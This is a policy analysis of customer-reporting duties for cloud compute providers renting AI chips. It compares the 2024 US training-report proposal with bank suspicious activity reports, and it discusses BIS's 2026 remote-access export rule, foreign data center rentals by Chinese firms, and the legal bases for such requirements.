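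The text has no compute threshold. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as the technology changed. In the meantime, President Biden's executive order set an interim threshold of more than 10^26 operations on a very large cluster. The Singapore company's computing order is about an eighth of that, so the provider would not have had to report it, however suspicious the company's ownership. The provider would have had to report a well-known French developer whose training run exceeded the threshold, even if nothing about the developer was suspicious.

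The proposal included four examples of transactions that count:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a model that meets the conditions on a US provider's machines.
- A US company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model.
- A US company agrees to train a smaller model for a foreign client, but changes during training give it reason to believe that the model will meet the conditions after all.
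- A US company trains such a model for a foreign client on machines in someone else's building. The company doing the training has to report it.

The duty depended on the provider's "knowledge", a term borrowed from the export rules. Under those rules, a company has knowledge of a fact if it is certain of it or aware that it is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if the company deliberately avoided the facts. The preamble in the Federal Register (2024) uses a broader standard, under which a provider would break the rule by failing to report a transaction that it "knows or should know" about. That could include an honest provider that missed something. Commerce also asked the public which red flags, if any, should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training such a model. Such a presumption would make it hard for a provider to defend itself by saying it had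 never looked at the customer's usage.

A provider would have had 15 calendar days to file, counted from the transaction or from learning of it. The definition of a transaction includes proposed ones, so the period might have begun before anyone signed a contract. The deadlines for foreign resellers are inconsistent. A reseller would have had 15 days from learning of a transaction to tell the US provider, but the provider would have had to file within 30 days of the transaction. A reseller that learned of a transaction 40 days after it happened could have waited until day 55 to tell the provider, 25 days after the provider's deadline.

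The report would have contained much the same identity and payment details as the provider's own file on the customer. It would also have given the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the training practices and the type of AI chip. It would have described how the customer protected its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and any security incidents in the past four years that had exposed them or caused other major damage. The provider would have had to certify all this as "true, correct, and complete", although it could have learned most of the security information only from the customer. The report would have had no field for the model's purpose or the provider's opinion of the customer.

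BIS could then ask about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. The provider had 15 days to answer. If it discovered a mistake in a report, it had 15 days to correct it.

### What to borrow from banks

Banks have filed suspicious activity reports (SARs) since 1996. The current rule is in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*.

| Feature | Bank SAR | 2024 AI training report |
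| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | The bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect | The provider has knowledge, including awareness of a high probability |
| Deadline | 30 days after first detecting the facts, or 60 if there is no suspect | 15 days |
| Telling the customer | Forbidden | No ban |
| Protection from lawsuits | Yes | None stated |
| Retention | Five years from filing | None stated for the reports; two years for identity records |

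Parts of the bank standard suit compute well. A bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it isn't the sort the customer would normally make and the bank, after examining the available facts, knows of no reasonable explanation. An order for 31 times more compute than its stated purpose requires presents much the same problem. The bank standard also covers attempted transactions, so a provider would still have to report a customer who withdraws an order when the provider starts asking questions.

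The 30-day deadline is too long for a three-month rental. It would make sense to also keep the bank rule's requirement to telephone law enforcement immediately about an ongoing crime and then file the report as usual. A provider that found a customer copying a stolen model to its servers shouldn't spend 12 days preparing a report before it alerts law enforcement.

Five years is a better retention period than two, since a model may stay in use long after the rental that produced it. Notes on decisions not to report should be kept as long as the reports.

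Providers also seem to need protection from liability. A bank that files a SAR, even voluntarily, is protected from lawsuits over the disclosure and over its failure to tell the customer. Without similar protection, a cloud company's lawyers might advise against any report that the customer could call a breach of confidence. But several of the largest cloud companies sell AI models in competition with their own customers, so the protection should exclude reports that the provider knows to be false. Otherwise, a provider could safely file a false report to delay a rival.

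Banks' secrecy rules are harder to apply to computing providers. No bank employee may reveal a SAR or anything that would show that one exists. If a court subpoenas a SAR, the bank has to refuse and notify FinCEN. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) explains that disclosure could warn suspects, discourage banks from reporting, and endanger the people who file.

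The ban covers less than many banks had assumed. They may ask a customer about the purpose of a transaction and the source of the money, and may tell the customer that they are restricting or closing an account because of suspected fraud. They may discuss the underlying facts even if a knowledgeable customer could guess that a report exists. By the same reasoning, a cloud company could ask the Singapore company all its questions and tell it that the order was on hold, as long as it didn't mention a report.

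Secrecy achieves little when the criterion is public and the customer openly meets it. A company headquartered in Shanghai would know from the published profile that its provider had to report it. It seems better to warn every large customer in the contract that the provider may have to report it, and to keep individual reports secret. However, a customer can't correct a report it has never seen. The provider can remove some errors by asking the customer questions before filing, and the unit should let customers correct basic facts such as ownership without confirming that a report exists.

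### Does service continue while government decides?

The SAR rule doesn't require a bank to freeze or close an account, and the 2024 proposal's section on training reports didn't require providers to pause a foreign customer's training. Leaving the customer's access in place is a reasonable default for a census, where most customers are legitimate, but it works poorly against a customer who needs only three months.

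If the Singapore company started on day 0, it would have completed 28 percent of its rental by day 25, when the unit first replied. Under the 30-day deadline that banks have, with the unit still taking ten days to reply, the figure would be 44 percent. If the deadline were extended to 60 days, it would be 78 percent, and the government could intervene only when the project was nearly finished.

Stopping all of a customer's work as soon as the customer matches would also be a mistake. At $5 per chip-hour, 4,000 chips cost $480,000 a day, and most of the customers who match will have done nothing wrong. For new orders, it is cheaper to do the review before turning on the chips. If the review starts during the sales talks, it may not delay the customer at all.

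British money-laundering law has a procedure that could handle the remaining wait. A bank that suspects it is about to handle criminal property can ask the National Crime Agency for consent. If the agency doesn't answer within seven working days, the bank may go ahead, and if it refuses, the bank normally has to wait another 31 days. A compute scheme could work the same way for new orders, with ten days for the unit to reply. If the unit didn't reply in time, the provider could release the chips, so the government would bear the consequences of its own delay.

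The provider should normally continue serving a customer whose training is already under way, without adding chips. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so if the unit ordered a pause, the customer would lose time and money but not the work. A pause would do more harm to a company that runs a chatbot, since its users would lose the service immediately. None of this applies where sanctions or export law already forbids the sale.

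Egan and Heim would let the government direct a provider to pause or end service to anyone "found to be in violation of the scheme". A customer under review hasn't yet violated anything, so the unit would need a separate power to order a short hold.

### The crying-wolf model

A provider that fears a penalty for missing a dangerous customer can protect itself by reporting almost everyone. Előd Takáts's *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006) presents the first formal model of this problem in banking. In the model, a bank monitors a transaction, sees an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering, and decides whether to report it. The government sees only whether there is a report, and then chooses how hard to investigate. If it proves money laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. There is no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

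As a simplified example of how the size of the fine changes the bank's behavior, suppose 100 of 10,000 transactions are money laundering and the bank's signal is right 90 percent of the time.

| Signal | Money laundering | Legal | Chance of money laundering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 90 | 990 | 1 in 12 |
| Low | 10 | 8,910 | 1 in 892 |

Suppose also that a report costs the bank $2,000 and that investigators uncover 10 percent of unreported money laundering. The expected cost of not reporting is

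chance of money laundering × chance of discovery × fine

With a fine of $1 million, failing to report a transaction costs the bank about $8,300 on average if the transaction is high-signal and about $110 if it is low-signal, so the bank reports only the high-signal ones. The government gets 1,080 reports, of which 90 are correct.

With a fine of $20 million, failing to report even a low-signal transaction has an expected cost of about $2,240, which is more than the cost of reporting it. The bank therefore reports all 10,000 transactions. The reports include all 100 cases of money laundering, but they give investigators no more information about where to look than if the bank had reported nobody.

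Takáts concludes that the best fine is a moderate one, high enough to make the bank monitor and report but too low to make it report everything. He also suggests charging banks a fee for each report, because every additional report makes the others less noticeable. Surprisingly, he finds that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government will already be investigating it more intensively, which raises the bank's risk of being caught. In the example, if investigators uncovered 20 percent of unreported cases instead of 10, a fine of $10 million would be enough to make the bank report everything.

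As evidence, Takáts points to the United States in the years before 2006. Fines rose, including one of $50 million against AmSouth Bank, and banks filed more reports, but money-laundering prosecutions fell. This fits the model, but it isn't a strong test, because investigators also had new priorities after the attacks of September 2001, which could have reduced prosecutions by themselves.

*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. It found that inspections led to more reports, especially when the authorities took some action afterwards, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure from a regulator can therefore produce useful reports as well as defensive ones, although an inspection is milder than a $50 million fine.

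The model assumes that a short report can't convey what the bank knows, and that nobody can later check what the bank saw. Both assumptions fit compute less well than banking. A provider reporting a $43 million order can write several pages, rate its own level of concern, and keep the usage records for inspection. The assumption about fines would still hold, since a scheme that punished only missed reports would push providers to file on every match. The obvious remedy is to protect a provider from punishment if it reviewed a match properly, wrote down its reasons and turned out to be wrong. That would probably do more good than a reporting fee, which might discourage a small cloud company from filing a useful report.

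### Report volumes and FinCEN's reforms

Financial companies filed about 4.6 million SARs in fiscal year 2023 by FinCEN's count, or more than 12,000 a day. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, 19 banks reported reviewing about 16 million alerts and filing about 640,000 SARs in a year. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of their SARs.

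The survey probably understates how much investigators use SARs, because they can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank and the lobby group had an interest in a low figure. Reports can also be useful in bulk. Morrison Foerster describes a September 2026 analysis in which FinCEN found about $12.7 billion in suspected digital-asset investment scams across 33,904 reports, a pattern no single bank could have seen. A compute scheme would receive far too few reports for this kind of analysis, but officials might still notice the same Cayman Islands holding company in reports from three providers.

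FinCEN has been trying to reduce the number of low-value reports. In October 2025, it issued guidance saying that a transaction near the $10,000 cash-reporting threshold doesn't by itself require a SAR, and that banks needn't do a separate review of every customer they have already reported. FinCEN said the aim was to stop banks from spending resources on work that gives investigators nothing they need.

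In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader change to banks' compliance programs that would give banks more freedom to concentrate on higher-risk areas (FinCEN, 2026). According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026), FinCEN accepts in the proposal that banks can't detect and report every illicit transaction, and bank regulators would have to consult FinCEN before any significant enforcement action. The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July to focus its supervision on "significant or systemic" failures. All of these were still proposals in late October.

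A rule FinCEN proposed on November 17, 2026 would codify an existing exemption from repeated ownership checks. Banks would still have to monitor customers for suspicious transactions, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* (2026).

Designers of a compute scheme can learn from the direction of these changes but shouldn't copy all of them. FinCEN is cutting paperwork in a system with millions of reports. A compute scheme would have perhaps a hundred frontier customers, so it is more likely to produce too few reports than too many, at least until the government lowers the threshold.

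### Signs of a failing process

Reports with no narrative are the easiest problem to spot. If a provider leaves the assessment blank, or pastes the same paragraph into every report, it is probably filing to protect itself. The unit could send such reports back without extending the original deadline.

A large provider that files no reports may also have a problem, depending on how many large customers it has. If 30 customers are above the threshold and the profile wrongly flags 2 percent, the provider should expect less than one mistaken match, so a year without reports is little evidence of a problem. With 1,000 such customers it should expect about 20 mistaken matches, and if it filed no reports, an inspector would want to see how it cleared every match. Providers should therefore tell the unit every year how many large customers, matches and reports they had.

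Reports can surge after a penalty because companies file overdue reports or because they file defensively. Egan and Heim recount that US banks largely ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Many of those reports were presumably overdue. To distinguish the two causes, the unit would have to compare the share of reports it found useful before and after the penalty. The penalty worked if useful reports rose in proportion to the total.

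Providers need feedback from the unit to improve their reports, and they have little reason to write them carefully if they never hear back. Secrecy limits what officials can tell them about an investigation, but officials could still mark each report as useful, incomplete or of no interest, and say which fields were missing.

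## Reaching data centers in other countries

A reporting duty in US law would mainly cover US providers. If the Singapore company rented its 4,000 chips from a Malaysian cloud company instead of an American one, the provider would not have to check the company against the high-risk profile, and US officials would get no report. Chinese companies have rented advanced American chips this way, and BIS's November 2026 rule is meant to control these rentals.

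### Two rentals by ByteDance

*China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* (Tom's Hardware) describes a plan, first reported by the Wall Street Journal, for ByteDance to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. Aolani Cloud would own and run the chips, which were worth around $2.5 billion. Aolani had only about $100 million of hardware at the time, and it wasn't clear who was funding the expansion. In TPP, 36,000 B200s equal about 82,000 H100s, well over the 48,000 that could do a 10^26 FLOP training run in 60 days.

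According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, investors set up Aolani in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands, and Aolani had rented H100s to ByteDance since February 2025. Nvidia knew about the arrangement and said the export rules were designed to allow companies to build and run clouds outside controlled countries.

The other rental was smaller, but the evidence for it comes from a company filing. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that the British cloud company Nscale rented out the chips in Norway to Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance. Spring supplied 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US share sale did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. Checking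 just the customer's name and address would not have revealed the link to ByteDance.

Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Even half that share would be a large gap in the export controls.

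### When a supplier needs a license

The November rule works mainly through the sale of hardware. A new section of the EAR, 744.24, requires a license to supply advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if the supplier knows they are going to a foreign data center that gives restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or one of the 22 D:5 countries. BIS decides on applications case by case, and the usual license exceptions don't apply.

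The limit counts only the computing that restricted companies can use. A data center with 50,000 chips is under the limit if it has no such customers, but renting 334 B200s to a company in Beijing would put it over. Law firms describe the count differently when there are several restricted customers. Katten refers to compute provided to one restricted company and advises data centers to keep a total for each customer group. WilmerHale refers to the access that restricted companies receive at a data center, which suggests a single total for all of them. An operator with several Chinese customers would be safer adding their computing together.

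Data centers that are linked, even only digitally, count as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve restricted customers from their other machines.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that customers from elsewhere also count if they train or provide models for a restricted company. Providing models is a very broad category. For example, a French developer that ran its chatbot on chips in Norway and sold subscriptions to a firm in Shanghai would seem to count, though BIS may not have meant to cover such cases.

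### What the supplier has to find out

The rule uses the ordinary export-law standard of knowledge but makes it hard for a supplier to avoid knowing. The customer checks that the supplier obtains from the data center must cover whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. According to National Law Review, BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

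This question about ownership and control is broader than the license test, which depends on headquarters. The difference may explain why law firms describe the test differently. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be interpreting "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership.

If the data center can't or won't give enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the red flag before going ahead. A data center that tells its supplier nothing is therefore in much the same position as one that admits having large Chinese customers.

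A data center's customers can also change after it buys its chips. If an operator later starts providing computing above the limit to restricted companies, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a license, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Legal 500 adds that suppliers who ship without a license must notify recipients of this requirement in specified circumstances.

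### Existing customers and recommender systems

Data centers that were already serving restricted companies above the limit have 90 days from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which prohibition these licenses would lift. The most obvious practical threat is that the operator could no longer buy American chips, which would worry an expanding company more than one that already has all the chips it needs.

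The exclusion for recommender systems could be valuable to ByteDance because TikTok depends on recommending videos. But the computing must be used only for recommendations, and the supplier has to tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP it gets and what checks the supplier made. Katten also found that BIS's document contradicts itself, because the rule excludes these systems while the introduction allows operators to keep serving them for 90 days and then requires a license.

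BIS says some of these rentals were already illegal. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. BIS now interprets this to include chips in someone else's data center if such an entity uses more than half of the total compute. It encourages companies that broke the rule to disclose this voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable, and BIS's authority for some parts of the new rule is also disputed.

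Companies had some reason to think otherwise. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) told genuine data center operators who were otherwise complying with the rules that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using their chips. Nvidia may have anticipated the stricter interpretation, since it had reportedly told data centers to limit Chinese customers to 49 percent of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

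### Monthly reports from five countries

BIS now also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation explains that the four Asian countries have been hubs for chips bound for China or rented by Chinese labs. Brazil's inclusion surprised him more, but he noted its weaker rules on disclosing who operates a business. Holland & Knight also lists a license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

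In the five countries, a recipient whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States is exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. National Law Review (2026) lists the contents:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product, its export classification, its TPP and the quantity
- the date of the transaction.

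The report is due on the first business day of the following month. It would show BIS that an American cloud company had received 5,000 chips in Johor, but it could not include customers who rented those chips a year later.

### The rule applied to one operator

Suppose a Malaysian company has data centers in Johor and Cyberjaya, with software that moves jobs between them. It has 1,500 B200s and wants to buy 500 more from a server maker in Taiwan.

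| Customer | Site | B200s | TPP | Counts toward the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore subsidiary of a games company in Hangzhou | Johor | 200 | 7.2 million | Yes, its ultimate parent is in China |
| French developer training a model for a Beijing bank | Johor | 100 | 3.6 million | Yes, the model is for a restricted company |
| Malaysian bank | Johor | 400 | 14.4 million | No |
| Malaysian subsidiary of the same games company | Cyberjaya | 150 | 5.4 million | Yes, its ultimate parent is in China |
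| Shanghai retailer, for product recommendations only | Cyberjaya | 300 | 10.8 million | Probably not, if the supplier files the report |
| Company that will not name its owners | Cyberjaya | 250 | 9.0 million | Unknown |

The restricted customers have 10.8 million TPP in Johor and 5.4 million in Cyberjaya. Each site is under the limit, but the sites are linked, so the total is 16.2 million. The games company alone has 12.6 million, so the operator would be over the limit even if BIS counted each corporate group separately.

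The server maker therefore needs a license under section 744.24 to supply the 500 chips, and it also needs one because they are going to a Malaysian company in Malaysia. The operator needs its own license by February 17 to keep serving its existing restricted customers at this level. If an American cloud company owned the two sites, the server maker could file monthly reports instead of getting the license for Malaysia, but section 744.24 would still apply.

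If the games company left, the known total would fall to 3.6 million, but the total would be 12.6 million if the company with the unnamed owners turned out to be Chinese. The server maker would have to find out who the owners are or apply for a license under section 744.24.

The operator could also get under the limit by cutting the link between its sites. Johor would then have 10.8 million and Cyberjaya 5.4 million, and the games company could keep all 350 of its chips. A large customer could similarly rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. This is less practical for training models than for running finished ones, but still possible. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* cites a report that the Chinese developer Moonshot combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers to train its Kimi K3 model,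 and that engineers improved the networking between the separate data centers. If a customer made such links itself, the operators might not know that their sites were being used together.

### Licenses instead of customer reports

In Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider that finds a high-risk customer tells the government, whereas under the November rule it tells its chip supplier, which keeps the information in case BIS asks for it. BIS will mostly hear about a particular customer when someone applies for a license, claims the recommender exclusion or admits to a violation. If a data center wrongly decides that a customer has no Chinese parent, and its supplier accepts this, BIS may never hear of the customer.

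The rule also has no equivalent of the high-risk profile. A company with unexplained funding and an order 31 times what its project needs raises no issue under section 744.24, as long as it can show that nobody from a restricted country is behind it or receiving its models.

BIS's approach has one big advantage abroad. A Malaysian cloud company could ignore a US law requiring it to report its customers, but it can't easily ignore the company that sells it chips. The drawback is that the supplier becomes the main check on the data center, even though it wants the sale. Cloud companies may also be reluctant to show their customer lists to Nvidia, which supplies their competitors.

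BIS could move closer to the 2023 proposal by making customer reports a condition of each license. For example, an operator that wanted 500 more chips would agree to compare its large customers with a profile and report the matches. The condition would cover only operators that needed a license, but those are the ones with large restricted customers or sites in the five countries.

### Remote users of H200s in China

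BIS has already asked for lists of remote users in a different setting, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule took effect on January 15, 2026, and allows case-by-case decisions on exports from the United States to China or Macau of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. BIS would normally have refused these exports before. Chinese companies' data centers in other countries still face a presumption of denial, so ByteDance might have a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Beijing than for one in Johor, Malaysia.

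An applicant has to list any intended remote users that are located or headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The applicant gets this information from the recipient or another party to the transaction. It also has to describe the checks the recipient makes to keep out military and intelligence users, weapons programs and companies on the Entity List.

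If the recipient rents out the chips, the applicant must also verify that renters may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to users not listed in the application, unless BIS authorizes it, and that they may not let prohibited users run those models remotely. Customers keep their models after a rental ends, a problem that these conditions address and a rental limit can't solve. The conditions would be very hard to enforce, because someone can copy weights in hours and BIS has little ability to inspect computers in China.

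This is probably the closest that current US rules come to giving officials a list of cloud customers. But the list covers *intended* users at the time of the application, and the rule sets no schedule for updating it. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 hours of extra paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That seems far too little time for an exporter to find out who will rent chips from a Chinese cloud company.

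The rule may also have produced few lists so far. The Decoder reports that China approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s in January 2026, but according to a later Tom's Hardware article on Moonshot, Beijing has been blocking H200s at the border to protect its own chip industry.

An earlier US plan, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have let approved companies build data centers abroad without a separate license for each shipment, in exchange for reporting directly to BIS. Companies with the broadest approval would also have had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain partner countries, according to Mondaq. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how useful the reports would have been.

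### What other governments require

The countries that host these data centers collect more information about chips than about customers. Malaysia introduced a permit requirement for high-performance US chips in July 2025 to stop people from re-exporting them. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures could expose smuggling, though they would not reveal that ByteDance was renting the chips. For example, a site that imported 10,000 chips but used only enough power for 2,000 might have sent the rest elsewhere.

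Singapore is still assessing the November rule, according to Garekar (2026), *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. Its authorities have acted on suspected smuggling, and The Decoder reports nine arrests. But Singapore doesn't appear to require cloud companies to report large AI customers.

The European Union gets some of the same information from developers. Its AI Act requires a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP to notify the European Commission within two weeks, provided the Act applies to that model. This is closer to Egan and Heim's census than anything in current US law, but it relies on developers to report themselves. A developer that never offered its model in Europe might not have to notify the Commission, even if it had trained the model on rented chips in another region. The United Kingdom appears to have no comparable requirement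 for developers or cloud companies.

China has required many internet companies to verify their users' real names since its Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, and its large cloud providers ask customers for identification. Chinese officials may therefore find it easier than American officials do to learn who is renting a domestic server. The system also helps the government monitor its citizens, so other countries might not want to copy it.

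### The FATF and the Egmont Group

Two international bodies in banking could serve as models for the matching rules that Egan and Heim wanted abroad. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, and countries evaluate one another against its standards. It can't fine anyone, but its main sanction, a list of countries with weak controls, makes foreign banks more cautious about doing business in those countries. The Egmont Group lets the national units that receive banks' reports exchange information, and it has more than 170 members, including FinCEN.

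A body like the FATF for compute could begin with the few countries that have most of the world's advanced AI chips. They would need to agree on a threshold, a minimum identity check and when a provider must report. Evaluations of each country would matter as much as the standards. For example, an evaluator could examine how a Malaysian cloud company had checked its ten largest customers and whether the regulator had ever looked at the files.

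An equivalent of the Egmont Group could find customers who split their orders among several countries, as long as the national units received information on customers below the threshold. The units would also need rules on how they could use one another's information, because a country might share it for a safety investigation but not to help another country's chipmakers.

China is a member of the FATF, a system that works largely because most governments, including China's, have their own reasons to fight money laundering. China has no such reason to help the United States find Chinese companies that are evading export controls, so an international scheme for export control would probably have to be a coalition without it. A scheme to identify developers of exceptionally dangerous models might eventually include China, if the two sets of rules were kept separate.

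For now, the United States relies more on pressure than on negotiating a standard. The Vanguard USA reports that Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may impose import restrictions or add organizations to the Entity List. Pressure is quicker, but a government that cooperates only under threat has little reason to look hard for hidden customers.

### Would customers go elsewhere?

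The usual argument against the United States acting alone is that customers will move to providers that ask fewer questions, so the country would lose business and learn less about those customers. *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied against the remote-access rule, arguing that it would backfire on the United States.

The argument is strong against a duty that applies only to American cloud companies. ByteDance has rented from American clouds, from Aolani in Malaysia and from Nscale in Norway, so it evidently has a choice of providers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes a similar case, in which INF Tech of Shanghai used an Indonesian company's chips in Jakarta. These cases show that foreign clouds can grow quickly to serve Chinese demand, but not that identity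 checks drove the customers away, because US chip controls had already given Chinese companies a reason to rent abroad.

A rule attached to the chips is harder to avoid by changing providers. Section 744.24 covers a B200 in Norway as well as one in Malaysia, whoever owns the data center. To avoid it legally, a customer has to stay below the limit, switch to chips outside US control or rent in the United States. Oddly, the rule could therefore send Chinese customers toward American data centers, where no general duty requires the provider to identify them. Some, however, may not want their data within reach of American courts.

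Switching to Chinese chips is currently difficult. Asianet Newsable reports waits of up to six months for the large Chinese servers that run frontier models, and Moonshot was seeking more Nvidia chips for its next model. The Tech Portal cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity in overseas data centers before the rule arrived, which suggests they lacked equally good chips at home.

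That could change as Chinese chips improve. If the rule increases demand for them, it may speed up that improvement, as opponents of export controls often argue. But Beijing was already discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20 and H200 before the rule, so it seems likely to build up its own chip industry whatever BIS does, and the rule's additional effect may be fairly small.

Individual cloud companies could suffer serious commercial losses, especially those that depend on one Chinese customer. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (October 2026) reported that Aolani planned to expand in Malaysia from about 80 megawatts to as much as 580 by the end of 2027. Aolani said the new capacity would serve large cloud companies and AI firms from around the world. If it can find enough customers for those data centers without ByteDance, the fear of lost business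 was exaggerated, but Nvidia will have a much better case if the buildings stay empty or Aolani installs Chinese chips in them.

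## Legal authority and limits on disclosure

The November rule depends on BIS's power over exports, which is of little use when an American company rents chips located in the United States. Egan and Heim's scheme would need a law that lets the government question cloud companies about both American and foreign customers. It would also have to comply with older laws that restrict what those companies can tell officials.

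### Which laws could support the duty

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) gives the president broad powers once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The president can then regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and can require people to keep records of those transactions and report them. In January 2021, President Trump used IEEPA to issue Executive Order 13984, which directed the Department of Commerce to require cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

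IEEPA covers services as well as goods, so it could support a duty to report the Singapore company, whether an American provider's chips were in Virginia or Malaysia. It could not normally apply to the Texas company, which has only American owners, or to Google when it trains models on its own chips. The order relies on an emergency declared over foreign hacking, so the president might need to declare a different one to ask about biological weapons.

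Commerce's 2024 proposal covered less than IEEPA allows. In AGORA's copy, the proposed rule exempts an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, a term that includes any company organized in the United States and anyone located there. The Boston drug-discovery company would therefore be exempt even though its founder has a Chinese passport, which seems right. But a Delaware subsidiary of the Shanghai chipmaker could also be exempt, if nobody owned at least 25 percent of the chipmaker and the executives who ran the subsidiary lived in California. A new rule under IEEPA could close this gap, because the chipmaker is foreign and has an interest in its subsidiary's contracts.

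Allison and Triolo warned in 2024 that overuse of emergency powers might provoke a court challenge that could weaken the whole US sanctions system. IEEPA also has exceptions for personal communications and informational materials, which federal judges cited in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A duty to keep records should be easier to defend in court than a ban, because it doesn't stop anyone from communicating.

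The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the basis for the EAR, lets BIS control items that leave the United States and what happens to them afterwards, including a change of use or user within a foreign country. BIS can also attach conditions to a license. For example, its January 2026 rule on H200s requires "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" against unauthorized remote access as a condition of some exports. BIS could probably use such conditions to ask an American company about its own use of chips in Malaysia. But National Law Review (2026) points out that chips in a US data center have not been exported, so the November rule does not cover them.

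The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president collect information on industries that matter to national defense. President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 to require American companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters, including those they ran on their own chips. Critics thought this stretched a law meant for military production. Congress also has to renew most of the act every few years, which makes it an unreliable basis for a permanent scheme.

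A new statute could cover all customers, including Americans. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, and it required banks to report on American customers through the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970.

| Legal basis | Foreign customers | American customers | In-house compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEEPA | Yes, if the provider is American | Only if there is a foreign interest, such as a Chinese parent | Normally no |
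| Export Control Reform Act | Yes for chips abroad; apparently not for chips in the United States | Not in the United States | Only abroad, probably through license conditions |
| Defense Production Act | Doubtful | Yes, if the request concerns national defense | Yes, on the same condition |
| New statute | Yes, if the provider is under US jurisdiction | Yes | Yes |

### What survived the revocation of Executive Order 14110

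Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. This ended the order's instruction to Commerce to require reports on foreign AI training, including the interim threshold of 10^26 operations, and its reporting requirement for American developers. BIS had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required the American developers to report quarterly, but it never finalized the rule.

Executive Order 13984 appears to still be in force. It supports identity checks, record-keeping and restrictions on particular foreign customers, but it does not require reports on AI training, so Biden's order added them. Revoking Biden's order did not change IEEPA, so a president could restore the training reports for foreign customers with a new order and a new rule. Extending them to American customers would need another legal basis.

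### Is renting out computing power an export?

For years BIS did not treat providing remote access to computing as an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Wiley Rein, a law firm, notes that BIS took the same view of software on a US server, as long as foreign users could run it but not download it.

The November 2026 rule avoids contradicting this directly by regulating the chips. The 2018 act defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. BIS treats a Malaysian data center as making such a transfer if it starts renting too much capacity to restricted companies, even though the chips stay in the same rack. BIS has a reasonable argument under this definition, since the use of the chips has changed. The counterargument is that the data center still owns and runs the chips and has only sold a service.

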